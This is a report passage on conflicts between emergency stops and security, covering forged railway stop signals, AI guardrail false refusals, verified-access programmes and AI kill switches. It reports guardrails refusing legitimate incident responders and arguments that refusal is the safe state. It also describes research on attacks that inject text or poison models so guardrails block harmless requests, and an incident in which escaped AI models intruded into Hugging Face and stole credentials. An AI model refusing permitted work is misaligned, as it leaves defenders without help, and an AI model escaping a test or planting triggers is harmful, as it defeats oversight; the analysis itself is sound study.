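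The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-1727. Its *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that an attacker with a software-defined radio, which a computer can set to imitate other radios, could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The flaw scores 8.1 out of 10 for severity under version 3 of the standard scoring rules and 7.2 under version 4. CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

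Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits, and Chris Butera of CISA disagree about how hard an attack would be. Smith claims that equipment costing less than $500 could control the brakes from a very long distance. Butera says an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. CISA's advisory says the flaw cannot be exploited remotely, which supports Butera on distance, but it also lists the attack's complexity as low. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* includes both men's statements and reports that Smith found the flaw in 2012, then later learned that somebody had reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. By his account, the association wanted proof from a real railway, which was hard to supply without endangering a train. The industry now plans to upgrade about 25,000 locomotive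 devices and 45,000 rear devices, and expected to start in 2026.

Taiwan High Speed Rail had a more modern radio system, in which each handset has its own identity number, but this gave little protection. Prosecutors say a 23-year-old student named Lin obtained a handset and the network's settings from a friend, guessed a valid user number and got in, because the system could not verify whether a user was authorised. They say he then held down the alarm key for three seconds at 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, on a bus near Taichung station. 聯合新聞網's *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年* takes this account from the indictment. Prosecutors want a two-year sentence. Lin's lawyers say he pressed the key by accident while the radio was in his pocket, according to CPO Magazine's *Taiwanese Student Halts High-Speed Rail Trains Using Software-Defined Radio Equipment*.

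Early reports disagreed about what happened next. Thubron's *A student halted multiple Taiwan bullet trains* noted that some outlets counted three trains and others four. CPO Magazine wrote that station staff told the drivers to brake. The indictment resolves most of these disagreements. The control centre's radio exchange automatically forwarded the alarm to drivers near the sender, who then braked by hand. Three of the trains were carrying passengers and the fourth was returning empty. The widely reported 48 minutes is the combined delay of all four trains, an average of 12 minutes each. Service had resumed by 11:43, after 20 minutes.

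The Taipei Times (2026) reported on 5 May that a legislator had told parliament Lin cracked seven layers of verification. If the indictment is right, those layers cannot have given much protection. Staff called the sender back after the alarm and got contradictory answers, and the company then found that all its own handsets were in place, according to an earlier report in the Taipei Times (2026). The Taiwanese operator, like the Polish one, discovered the fraud by asking questions after the trains had stopped. The design limited the harm because the exchange alerted only trains near the sender, so a single forged alarm could not halt the whole line.

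### Stops that nobody ordered

An attacker may be able to trigger an emergency stop without forging a command, because missing data can have the same effect. In March 2008, a contractor updated the software on an office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic readings from one of the plant's main control systems, and the software was designed to synchronize data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours. Control Global's *Safety and security* (2010) adds that the engineer who installed the update did not know that a restart would affect the control system.

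The safety system at Hatch did what its designers intended, since a plant that cannot confirm its water level should not keep running. But authentication would not have prevented the shutdown, because the office computer was a legitimate part of the network. An intruder on that computer could have caused the same outage by restarting it. The article also describes a US refinery where engineers found that a flood of network traffic, accidental or deliberate, could knock out the control and safety systems together. The safety systems would have failed safe and the plant would have stood idle, and the attack needed almost no skill. The refinery divided its network into zones with firewalls between them, and its safety system then ran for two years without incident. (One of the article's two authors was an executive of the firewall maker, so this is partly a supplier's account.)

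Railways that replace open radio tones with digital networks acquire a similar weakness. If trains must stop when the network fails, anyone who can disable the network can stop them all, whereas a forger in Poland reaches only the trains within range of a transmitter. On the evening of 23 June 2026, a fault in Germany's digital train radio stopped trains across the country for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026).

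The safe state for an automated car is called the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most regulators use, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi may stop at the kerb or in the middle of a lane. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless Cruise or Waymo car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. This required no radio or password, and the car could not distinguish a protest from a real obstruction.

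A power cut did the same on a larger scale on 20 December 2025. It darkened San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stood at junctions and held up traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that so many cars had asked at once that the answers came late. The confirmation step was a sensible precaution for a single car at a broken light, but it failed when the whole fleet needed it in the same hour.

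### What authentication would save

The cost of adding an identity check to a stop command can be set against its benefit in a simple calculation. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that a railway suffers two malicious stops a year at 50,000 euros each, and that authentication would cut them to 0.1 a year. The yearly saving is

(2 − 0.1) × 50,000 = 95,000 euros.

Authentication can also block a needed stop if a key has expired or a handset has lost its settings. Suppose that this raises the chance of a needed stop failing from 0.001 to 0.003, and that each failure costs 100 million euros. Each real emergency then carries an extra expected loss of 0.002 × 100 million = 200,000 euros. With one real emergency every ten years, the added loss averages 20,000 euros a year. Subtracting this from the 95,000 euros a year that authentication saves leaves a net saving of 75,000 euros a year,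 before the price of the equipment. Authentication would break even at 95,000 / 200,000 = 0.475 emergencies a year, or roughly one every two years.

The answer changes with quite modest changes to the assumptions. Each row below alters one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Yearly saving (euros) | Yearly added loss (euros) | Does authentication pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
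| One real emergency every year | 95,000 | 200,000 | No |
| One malicious stop in 19 years, which authentication prevents | about 2,600 | 20,000 | No |
| Quick checks after each stop cut its cost to 10,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | No, narrowly |
| One needless stop in 1,000 causes a disaster | 285,000 | 20,000 | Yes |

The third row roughly fits Taiwan. *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the railway had used the same radio parameters for 19 years, and *高鐵無線電遭「盜接」導致停駛延誤 交通部：1個月內檢討* (黃, 2026) calls the forged alarm unprecedented. That record didn't show how easy the attack was, so an accountant who looked only at the record on 4 April 2026 would have given poor advice by recommending against authentication. The method has now been in the newspapers as well. Poland went from a few isolated incidents to dozens of stopped trains within a week. The number of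 malicious stops is the least reliable input to the calculation, for the same reasons that security analysts are wary of frequencies in general.

The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. Most of the 95,000 euros is the value of punctual trains to the operator, while the 20,000 represents a small extra chance that passengers die. A regulator could reasonably give the risk to passengers more weight, or refuse to let the operator offset one figure against the other.

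### Whether authentication ends the conflict

On the unification view, the forged alarm in Taiwan exposed a design fault with a known fix. A handset can compute a message authentication code from a secret key in milliseconds. At 300 km/h, the line's top speed, a train covers about 83 metres in a second, so a ten-millisecond check adds less than a metre to the stopping distance. Authentication that fast nearly eliminates the conflict over delay, unless a person has to take part. In the five seconds a worker might spend typing a code, the train would travel more than 400 metres.

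The conflict over keys is harder to resolve. An attacker can record a genuine stop command and replay it later, so a secure message needs a counter or a time stamp, and the network may then reject genuine alarms from a handset whose clock has drifted. Changing the keys often limits the damage from a stolen handset, but each change can leave some handset with an old key, and nobody may notice until its owner presses the alarm. In the example above, authentication does more harm than good once more than about one in 95 needed stops fails. A badly managed key system could well have a higher failure rate than that.

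To prevent further false stops, Taiwan's high-speed rail operator recalled all its handsets, gave them new random identity numbers, encrypted the stored settings and added a detector that flags any identity registering in two places within a short time. 聯合新聞網's *無線電盜接案 高鐵增設監控巡檢機制、系統身分加密驗證* (2026) reports that it is also adding a cryptographic identity check. The new numbers are harder to guess and should not hinder workers with genuine handsets. The detector is harmless as long as it only raises a warning. If it also locked out the duplicated identity, an attacker who copied a worker's identity could block that worker's alarm and prevent a real emergency stop.

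Leaving the stop open and putting the check on the restart may be better than authenticating the stop. The Polish procedure works this way, and the table shows why it deserves more attention. If quick verification cuts the cost of a false stop from 50,000 to 10,000 euros, two false stops a year cost 80,000 euros less, and no genuine stop becomes less likely to work. Authentication has a smaller net gain of 75,000 euros. Once the quick check is in place, authentication would save only another 19,000 euros a year and would no longer be worth its added risk. Engineers can also limit how far one alarm reaches, as the Taiwanese exchange did. Neither measure protects against an attacker who sends a new alarm every time the trains start to move, so a railway facing such an attacker would need authentication.

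The rule that security measures must not impair essential functions does not settle the question. An emergency stop is an essential function, but so is keeping the trains running, if availability counts as essential, and a radio that accepts stop commands from anyone impairs it. A railway that assures safety and security separately would at least have two teams in a position to notice this conflict, provided that the security team's schedule for new keys is linked to the safety team's tests of the alarm. The trade-off view best fits the conflict that remains after good design, when someone must still decide how many failed alarms the railway will accept for a given reduction in false ones. Whoever decides who may stop an AI chip, model or agent faces the same choice.

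### When the stop is the danger

So far, needless stops have caused only delays and expense. PKP PLK said in 2023 that the false signals posed no threat to passengers, and Merchel says the same. Polish prosecutors nevertheless charged the two men from Białystok with causing an imminent danger to land traffic. In April 2025, Poland's internal security agency, ABW, arrested a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on the bridges of Wrocław for more than a year. ABW (2025) said there was a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. An operator has reason to reassure passengers, and an agency announcing an arrest has reason to stress the danger, so none of these statements can substitute for evidence of harm.

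Whether an emergency stop is safe depends on where and how the train stops. A train halted at a signal in open country is about as safe as a train can be, but one halted on a bridge or in a smoke-filled tunnel leaves passengers where rescuers can hardly reach them. In the US case, CISA warns that forged commands could overwhelm the brakes, which would leave the train in an unsafe state.

Cars give the clearest examples. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked and hit her, then tried to make the situation safe by pulling over towards the kerb, which dragged her about 20 feet. Earlier that year, San Francisco's fire department had complained that stationary robotaxis were getting in the way of its crews. Stopping in a lane reduces the risk to a car's own passengers but may endanger someone waiting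 for an ambulance.

If needless stops can injure people, preventing them is a safety measure as well as a security measure. In the last row of the table, one false stop in 1,000 leads to a loss of 100 million euros. This adds an expected 100,000 euros to the cost of each false stop, twice the cost of the delay. Authentication then saves 285,000 euros a year, and the break-even rises to 1.425 real emergencies a year. The antagonism is weaker in this case because the measure that keeps attackers out also protects passengers, but it remains because the same measure may still fail a worker in an emergency.

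### The missing counts

Four counts would settle most of these disputes: how often malicious or mistaken commands stop the equipment, how often people send a stop in a real emergency, how often such a stop fails or arrives late, and how often stopping itself hurts someone. Railways report collisions and derailments, but a false alarm that damages no train is easily left out of the statistics. Taiwan's transport safety board said that forged alarms like Lin's fall outside mandatory reporting, which covers events such as fires, derailments, collisions and passed signals. The railway says it texted the board that night anyway, but the board told legislators that it had received no notification.

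Failed stops are harder to count than false ones, because an alarm that stays silent leaves little trace unless an accident follows. 聯合新聞網's *台鐵爆今年100件缺失 區間車漏油無紀錄、 列車防護無線電故障* reports one such fault, found in 2026 by inspectors of Taiwan Railway, a separate company from the high-speed line. A train-protection radio in Kaohsiung was defective, and a trackside warning did not sound when it should have. The company said that none of the 99 defects from that series of inspections seriously affected safety. Still, alarms can fail for reasons unrelated to cryptography, so anyone who blames authentication for failed stops first needs to know how many happen without it.

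Real emergencies are too rare to show how often authenticated stops fail. If the stops failed three times in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts. A railway would therefore want at least 1,000 attempts without a failure before claiming a lower rate, which would take 10,000 years at one emergency every ten years. A network with thousands of handsets could run that many test alarms in weeks. The tests would have to include drills with expired keys, dead batteries and a failed network, because the most serious failure is one that disables every handset on the same day.

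## AI guardrails that refuse legitimate requests

A guardrail works as an emergency stop for a single request. When it classifies a request as harmful, it blocks the answer, and designers generally treat refusal as the safe state. But a needless refusal causes problems, as a needless stop does on the railways, and the person refused may be defending a computer network. An attacker can cause such refusals deliberately by planting text that makes the guardrail block harmless requests. A guardrail can also block a defender's request without any interference, when the work looks too much like an attack.

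### Refusals that an attacker provokes

Most research on attacks against guardrails concerns jailbreaks, in which a harmful request gets through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) examines whether an attacker could use the opposite error, false positives, to cut people off from a model.

They treat the guardrail as a *binary classifier*, a function f that returns 1 for an unsafe request and 0 for a safe one. The request is usually longer than what the user typed, because the user's software adds a template of standing instructions. Write u for the user's words, t for the template and u + t for the two joined together. The attacker wants a changed template t′ such that, for every harmless u,

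f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + t′) = 1.

The condition covers every harmless u because the attacker cannot know what the user will ask. An attacker who cannot reach the template may be able to corrupt the classifier so that it returns 1 for harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues consider four kinds of attacker. A *white-box* attacker can insert text into the template and has the guardrail's weights, which anyone can get if the developer publishes them. A *black-box* attacker can insert text but sees only how the system responds. A poisoner cannot change the user's software but can *fine-tune* the model (train it further) on examples in which harmless questions receive refusals. The fourth poisons the model so that it refuses only when a particular innocent-looking sentence, the *trigger*, appears, and then inserts that sentence into the template.

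To find the text to insert, a program starts from an openly forbidden request and repeatedly shortens and scrambles it, keeping versions that still get harmless questions blocked. A white-box attacker can calculate which changes will help most, while a black-box attacker has to guess. The result is a short string with no obvious meaning, which someone glancing at the template might overlook.

The harmless questions came from public collections of everyday queries, programming tasks and problems in maths, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers tested the inserted text on questions they had not used in the search for it. The targets were three versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier, the open chatbot Vicuna and two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The table gives the highest share of harmless requests that each attack blocked. A dash means they reported no result.

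| What the attacker can do | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert text, with the weights | 98.9% | – | – |
| Insert text, without the weights | 86.6% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tune on poisoned examples | – | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tune on poisoned examples and insert a trigger | – | 77.8% | 12.5% |

The white-box attack made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests by adding only about 30 characters of English words to the end of each one. Banning a list of toxic words from the added text made the text longer but hardly reduced the attack's effectiveness. The poisoning attack blocked 78% of requests to GPT-3.5 with only 20 poisoned examples, but it also required the trigger sentence in the template. The same attack on GPT-4o blocked about one request in eight.

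Zhang and colleagues tested two jailbreak defences designed by other researchers. One makes random changes to the text before the guardrail classifies it, and the other adds text that counteracts the attack. Both lowered the attack's success rate, but it stayed at 40% or higher. They also left the guardrail catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones, error rates that few providers would accept.

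Reading the template is a better remedy, since anyone who finds the inserted text can delete it. A strong attack should also be easy to notice. If a guardrail independently blocks a hypothetical one in 100 harmless requests, the chance of three refusals in a row is one in a million. A person who saw this would soon look for a cause, but an agent processing documents overnight might record the refusals and continue.

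### Old classifiers and current systems

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited set. They suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons better, but did not test this. It may matter as much that GPT-4o's refusals come from the model itself, whereas Llama Guard is a small separate classifier.

Current products often combine the two. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that smaller classifiers screen both requests and outputs. This arrangement resembles Llama Guard more than GPT-4o, but outsiders do not have the classifiers' weights and would have to attack them as a black box. Black-box results for the older systems range from 16% to 87%, so they give little idea of the rate for a current one.

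The attacker also needs a way to get the text into somebody else's request. Zhang and colleagues suggest software vulnerabilities, free templates that already contain the text, and dishonest insiders. Someone who can rewrite files on a victim's computer usually has more damaging options, although a run of refusals attracts less suspicion than a crash. Agents offer an easier route because an agent may copy a stranger's document into its own request, but the attacker then has less control over where in the request the text appears. In the closest experiment, which inserted text at random positions, Llama Guard 3 blocked 84% of requests when the attacker had access to its weights and 51% without that access. GPT-4o blocked only 12%.

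People who investigate intrusions are especially vulnerable to these refusals, because an intruder writes part of what they have to analyse. Every command the intruder runs may appear in the victim's logs. An intruder who expected the victim to use a hosted model could therefore add text solely to trigger its guardrail. In the case that follows, ordinary attack commands were enough to get the responders blocked, and they reported no text added for that purpose.

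### The lockout at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an AI system, which OpenAI later identified as a group of its own models that had broken out of a test. The responders wanted AI models to help them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events.

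According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's responders first tried to analyze the attack with leading models hosted by commercial providers. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run it. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

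Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own checked and ready before an incident, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Several commentators drew a stronger conclusion. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former head of AI policy, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said that responders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get responders' accounts flagged. Hugging Face depends on open models, so Delangue has a commercial reason to recommend them.

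Forlini attributes the refusals to one model from a leading US company, but Hugging Face referred to multiple models and did not name the providers or their country. The Stack mentioned the lockout alongside Anthropic's admission that its classifiers block some requests that are probably benign, but there is no evidence that Anthropic's models were among those that refused. OpenAI (2026) responded five days after the disclosure, saying that it had brought Hugging Face into its access programme for security professionals and encouraging other defenders to apply. In that statement, OpenAI did not say whether one of its models had refused to process the logs.

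The case shows that a guardrail can obstruct a defender, but not how often this happens or how long the delay lasted. The delay may have been short, since few companies are better equipped than this one to replace a hosted model immediately. A hospital with the same logs might have had neither the hardware nor anyone who knew how to run GLM-5.2. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, but it gave no figures.

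A low average can hide frequent refusals in a rare but legitimate kind of work. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that Fable 5's guardrails trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 1,000 were an incident investigation and the guardrails blocked every one of them, this would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the average.

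Even a true 5% would be troublesome for work on this scale. If responders split 17,000 events into 170 requests, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, they should expect eight or nine refusals. Their chance of getting through without any is 0.95^170, or about one in 6,000. In practice, the guardrail is most likely to block the batches with the most dangerous commands, which the responders most need to understand.

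### When responder and attacker send the same text

Suppose that a responder and an attacker submit exactly the same text, and that a classifier sees nothing else. It must block both with the same probability, q. It then wrongly blocks the responder with probability q and wrongly answers the attacker with probability 1 − q. For that text,

false-positive rate + miss rate = q + (1 − q) = 1.

More training can shift errors from one sender to the other but cannot reduce this sum, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes the two.

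A responder typically supplies a log and asks what happened, while an attacker asks for a command that will work. A classifier can use that difference, and it can also assess the answer, since an explanation of old commands is less dangerous than a new exploit. Better classifiers could probably have avoided some of Hugging Face's refusals. They would not avoid them all, because an attacker can pose as the victim, submit the log of a failed intrusion and ask why it failed, and the explanation would help the attacker fix the attack.

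In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign and calls any blocks on them likely false positives. It puts penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, in a category that the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases in this category differ by context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

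A short calculation shows why the sender's identity helps. Let p be the probability that the sender is an attacker, H the harm from helping an attacker, and B the cost of refusing a responder. Refusing is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If H is 1 million euros and B is 10,000 euros (both invented figures), a guardrail should refuse once p exceeds about 1%. If 20% of the people who send a certain kind of text are attackers, the guardrail should therefore refuse everyone who sends it, including the 80% who are defenders.

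Now suppose that the provider verifies its users, and that 95% of the responders but only 1% of the attackers have a verified account. Among verified senders,

p = (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.26%,

which is well below the threshold, so the guardrail should answer them.

An emergency raises the cost of a wrongful refusal. If a refusal during an intrusion costs the victim 500,000 euros, the threshold rises to one in three. A provider that verified nobody should then answer everyone, since only 20% of the senders are attackers. A provider that verifies its users should still refuse the unverified ones, because most responders have left that group and attackers make up about 83% of it:

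(0.20 × 0.99) / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

A victim without a verified account therefore has to convince the provider that the emergency is real, and an attacker can claim an emergency just as easily. Unless the provider can check the claim, it has to rely on identities it verified earlier.

### Verified access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that relax their guardrails for verified security professionals. OpenAI's programme started in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had a single level of access until October and now has three. Both programmes existed when Hugging Face's responders ran into the guardrails, so Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, overstated the gap when she said that no leading provider offered responders a verified way round the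 guardrails (SecureWorld, *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*).

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis | Two days |
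| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids and similar systems | None; reviewed with the US government |

Some genuine defenders will never meet the access requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic set. OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may request a live selfie. Organisations must show who they are and describe their security work, and Anthropic also requires them to attest to controls such as multi-factor login. Anthropic says it may reject an organisation because of the legal environment it operates in, or treat one more cautiously because it mainly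 serves military or law-enforcement customers.

Approval also covers less than a responder might expect. OpenAI lists incident response under Blue approval, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the more capable GPT-6 Astra, Blue reduces refusals only within organisations that also have Red approval, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it does not reduce them at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that approved users may still meet refusals. Many victims of an intrusion first call outside consultants, who need a separate approval from Anthropic to use its programme for clients. That approval takes about a week.

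### Getting access during an intrusion

In July, at the time of the lockout, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. Someone who applied on Saturday morning could have waited until Tuesday evening within that target. By October the target was seven business days, and by early December it was two days for Defense Access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. This is a single case, and the newsletter suggests that published work tied to a specific organisation helps an application. Neither company's description of its programme mentions a faster route for applicants under attack.

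Approval alone does not turn on access. At both companies, an organisation's administrator generally has to assign it to particular people or projects, and OpenAI leaves it off by default even then. Organisations therefore need to set up access before an intrusion. Hugging Face's analysis took hours, so a company that first applies during an intrusion will probably get its answer too late.

The rules that protect these accounts can also lock out their owners, just as an expired key can block a genuine railway alarm. Anthropic has required Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it no longer accepts such keys for this tier and recommends that programs prove their identity through the customer's own login system. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers, a customer of its developer platform that exceeds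 the user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, so a manager who adds colleagues during a crisis could cut off the whole team.

An intrusion makes these dependencies worse. One of the first things a victim does is cancel credentials the intruder may have stolen, as Hugging Face did. If responders reach the model through the same login system, shutting that system down to stop the intruder also cuts off their own access to the model. An organisation can avoid this by keeping a separate emergency account with its own hardware keys and testing it regularly, although this gives it another privileged account to protect.

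### What a stolen account is worth

A thief who takes over a verified account gets whatever that account's tier permits. Defense Access includes malware analysis and help confirming that a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds help developing exploits and other offensive tools, which are more useful to an intruder. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and by default it retains participants' data to look for misuse.

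The two companies have made access harder to steal. A physical security key will not log in to a fake website, so it defeats ordinary phishing. OpenAI accepts requests for its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model only from network addresses on an approved list. An API key that expires after seven days has an average of three and a half days left if it is stolen at a random moment, but the intruder at Hugging Face needed only a weekend. Someone who controls a responder's computer can also send requests from an approved address once the responder has logged in.

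On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user, so an attacker can target the least careful employee. Larger customers can follow the principle of least privilege and restrict approval to named roles or workspaces. A smaller group gives attackers fewer accounts to steal, but it also leaves fewer people able to respond to an intrusion that begins on a Sunday.

In the earlier calculation, 1% of attackers had verified accounts. If theft raised that share to 5%, p among verified senders would rise from 0.26% to about 1.3%, and the guardrail should start refusing verified responders too. With those figures, verification stops being useful at about 4%. That threshold depends entirely on how much harm we assume wrong refusals and wrong answers do, but under any such assumptions, each stolen account weakens the case for trusting the other verified accounts.

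### The case for strict guardrails

Anthropic gives the fullest defence of a strict guardrail. It accepts that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are likely to be harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only material inside the margin, which would do little harm. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users, so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

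The realistic alternative to a strict guardrail may be no public model at all. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails. The order barred access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. Legitimate users had no access until 1 July, almost three weeks later, which was a far longer interruption than any false positive would have caused.

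The same episode also shows how a guardrail can become stricter than the danger warrants. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it judged that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives in ordinary programming. A provider that lets a jailbreak through risks losing its product, while a wrongful refusal mainly harms the customer. The provider will therefore tend to set a wider safety margin than it would if it bore the consequences of both errors.

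Critics of strict guardrails point out that attackers can use open-weight models. They argue that if an attacker can get the same help from GLM-5.2, a hosted model's refusal prevents nothing, so H in the calculation is close to zero for that request. Anthropic partly agrees, because it tries to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other models cannot find but allows the discovery of many that they can. Andrew Ng, one of the critics, accepts in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but he would put more emphasis on responsible use than on making the tool itself safe.

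The disagreement is therefore largely about how much more capable hosted models are than open-weight ones. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, surpasses all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, a guardrail on exploit writing withholds a capability that attackers cannot get by downloading an open-weight model. This reasoning gives much less support to blocking the analysis of an old log, which GLM-5.2 could evidently do. For that task, the guardrail deprived the defender of help and would have hindered an attacker very little.

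In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia, an investigator who teaches a course on local models, recommends switching between local and hosted models according to the job. This gives a well-prepared responder a second way to finish the work. Industrial systems use the same approach, called defence in depth, and it has the same drawback there, since somebody has to maintain and secure the extra layer.

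Providers can make refusals less disruptive while keeping the guardrail. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user then gets a lower-quality answer instead of none, unless the second model also refuses. Providers can also narrow a guardrail's margin as they learn more. After launch, Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer benign requests. Narrowing the margin may also make refusals harder to provoke, since a harmless request further from the boundary should need more of a push to cross it, but this needs testing.

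According to the unification view, verifying defenders is good design that largely removes the conflict, as a push bar does for a fire door. Verification separates known defenders from strangers, but it does not currently help a victim in an emergency who has not applied in advance. The trade-off view therefore better describes the situation of unverified defenders, who include most small organisations. Somebody has to decide how many of them a guardrail may refuse in order to stop one attacker.

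### Measuring the errors and the delay

Providers could measure how often a guardrail wrongly blocks incident investigations by submitting logs from closed incidents, along with the questions the investigators asked. If it wrongly blocked none of about 300 different cases, they could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Testers should then repeat the exercise with text added to the logs, using only the access that an intruder would have. A guardrail that blocks 1% of clean logs and 50% of doctored ones gives an intruder an easy way to delay an investigation.

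The measured time for emergency access should run from the first refusal to the first useful answer, so that it includes delays from identity checks and administrators' settings. Unannounced weekend drills would show whether an unprepared victim gets help in hours or days. The slowest tenth of cases matters more than the average. If access regularly takes longer than an intrusion, providers need an emergency route or a looser guardrail for log analysis.

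The benefit of strict guardrails also needs measuring. Testers could give two matched teams the same intrusion exercise, one using the best open-weight model and the other using a hosted model with its cyber guardrails turned off. If the team with the hosted model did much better on some tasks, that would justify refusing even borderline requests related to those tasks. If the teams did equally well on a task, refusing it would mostly hurt defenders. Providers would also have to publish how many verified accounts attackers have taken over, since the case for trusting verified users depends on that number staying small.

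## Remote shutdown of AI chips, models and agents

A guardrail refuses a single request while the system keeps running. Some governments and researchers also want a way to shut down a dangerous system quickly and remotely. As with the forged stop signals on railways, anyone who steals that control can use it as well as its owner can. People use "kill switch" to mean stopping chips, models or agents, and stopping any one of these can leave something else running.

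| Target | What the stop does | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disables a processor, whatever it is computing | The same model on other chips |
| Model | Ends the provider's service to its customers | Copies of the weights that other people hold |
| Agent | Ends one task | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and open accounts |

### Nvidia's case against a switch in the chip

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, making it less powerful than the chips that US export rules kept out of China. The regulator cited recent proposals by American lawmakers to track exported chips.

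Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* appeared five days later. It denies that the company's chips contain a kill switch and argues that they never should. Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic lights as well as in data centres. A kill switch in the hardware would be a flaw that the owner could never remove, and Nvidia calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It would also undo defence in depth by deliberately creating a single point of failure. Nvidia compares it to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

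The strongest part of the argument concerns scale. A thief with one key that worked on every chip of a given type could disable them all in an afternoon. The manufacturer could instead give each chip its own key, but someone would then have to store millions of keys, and attackers would try to steal them.

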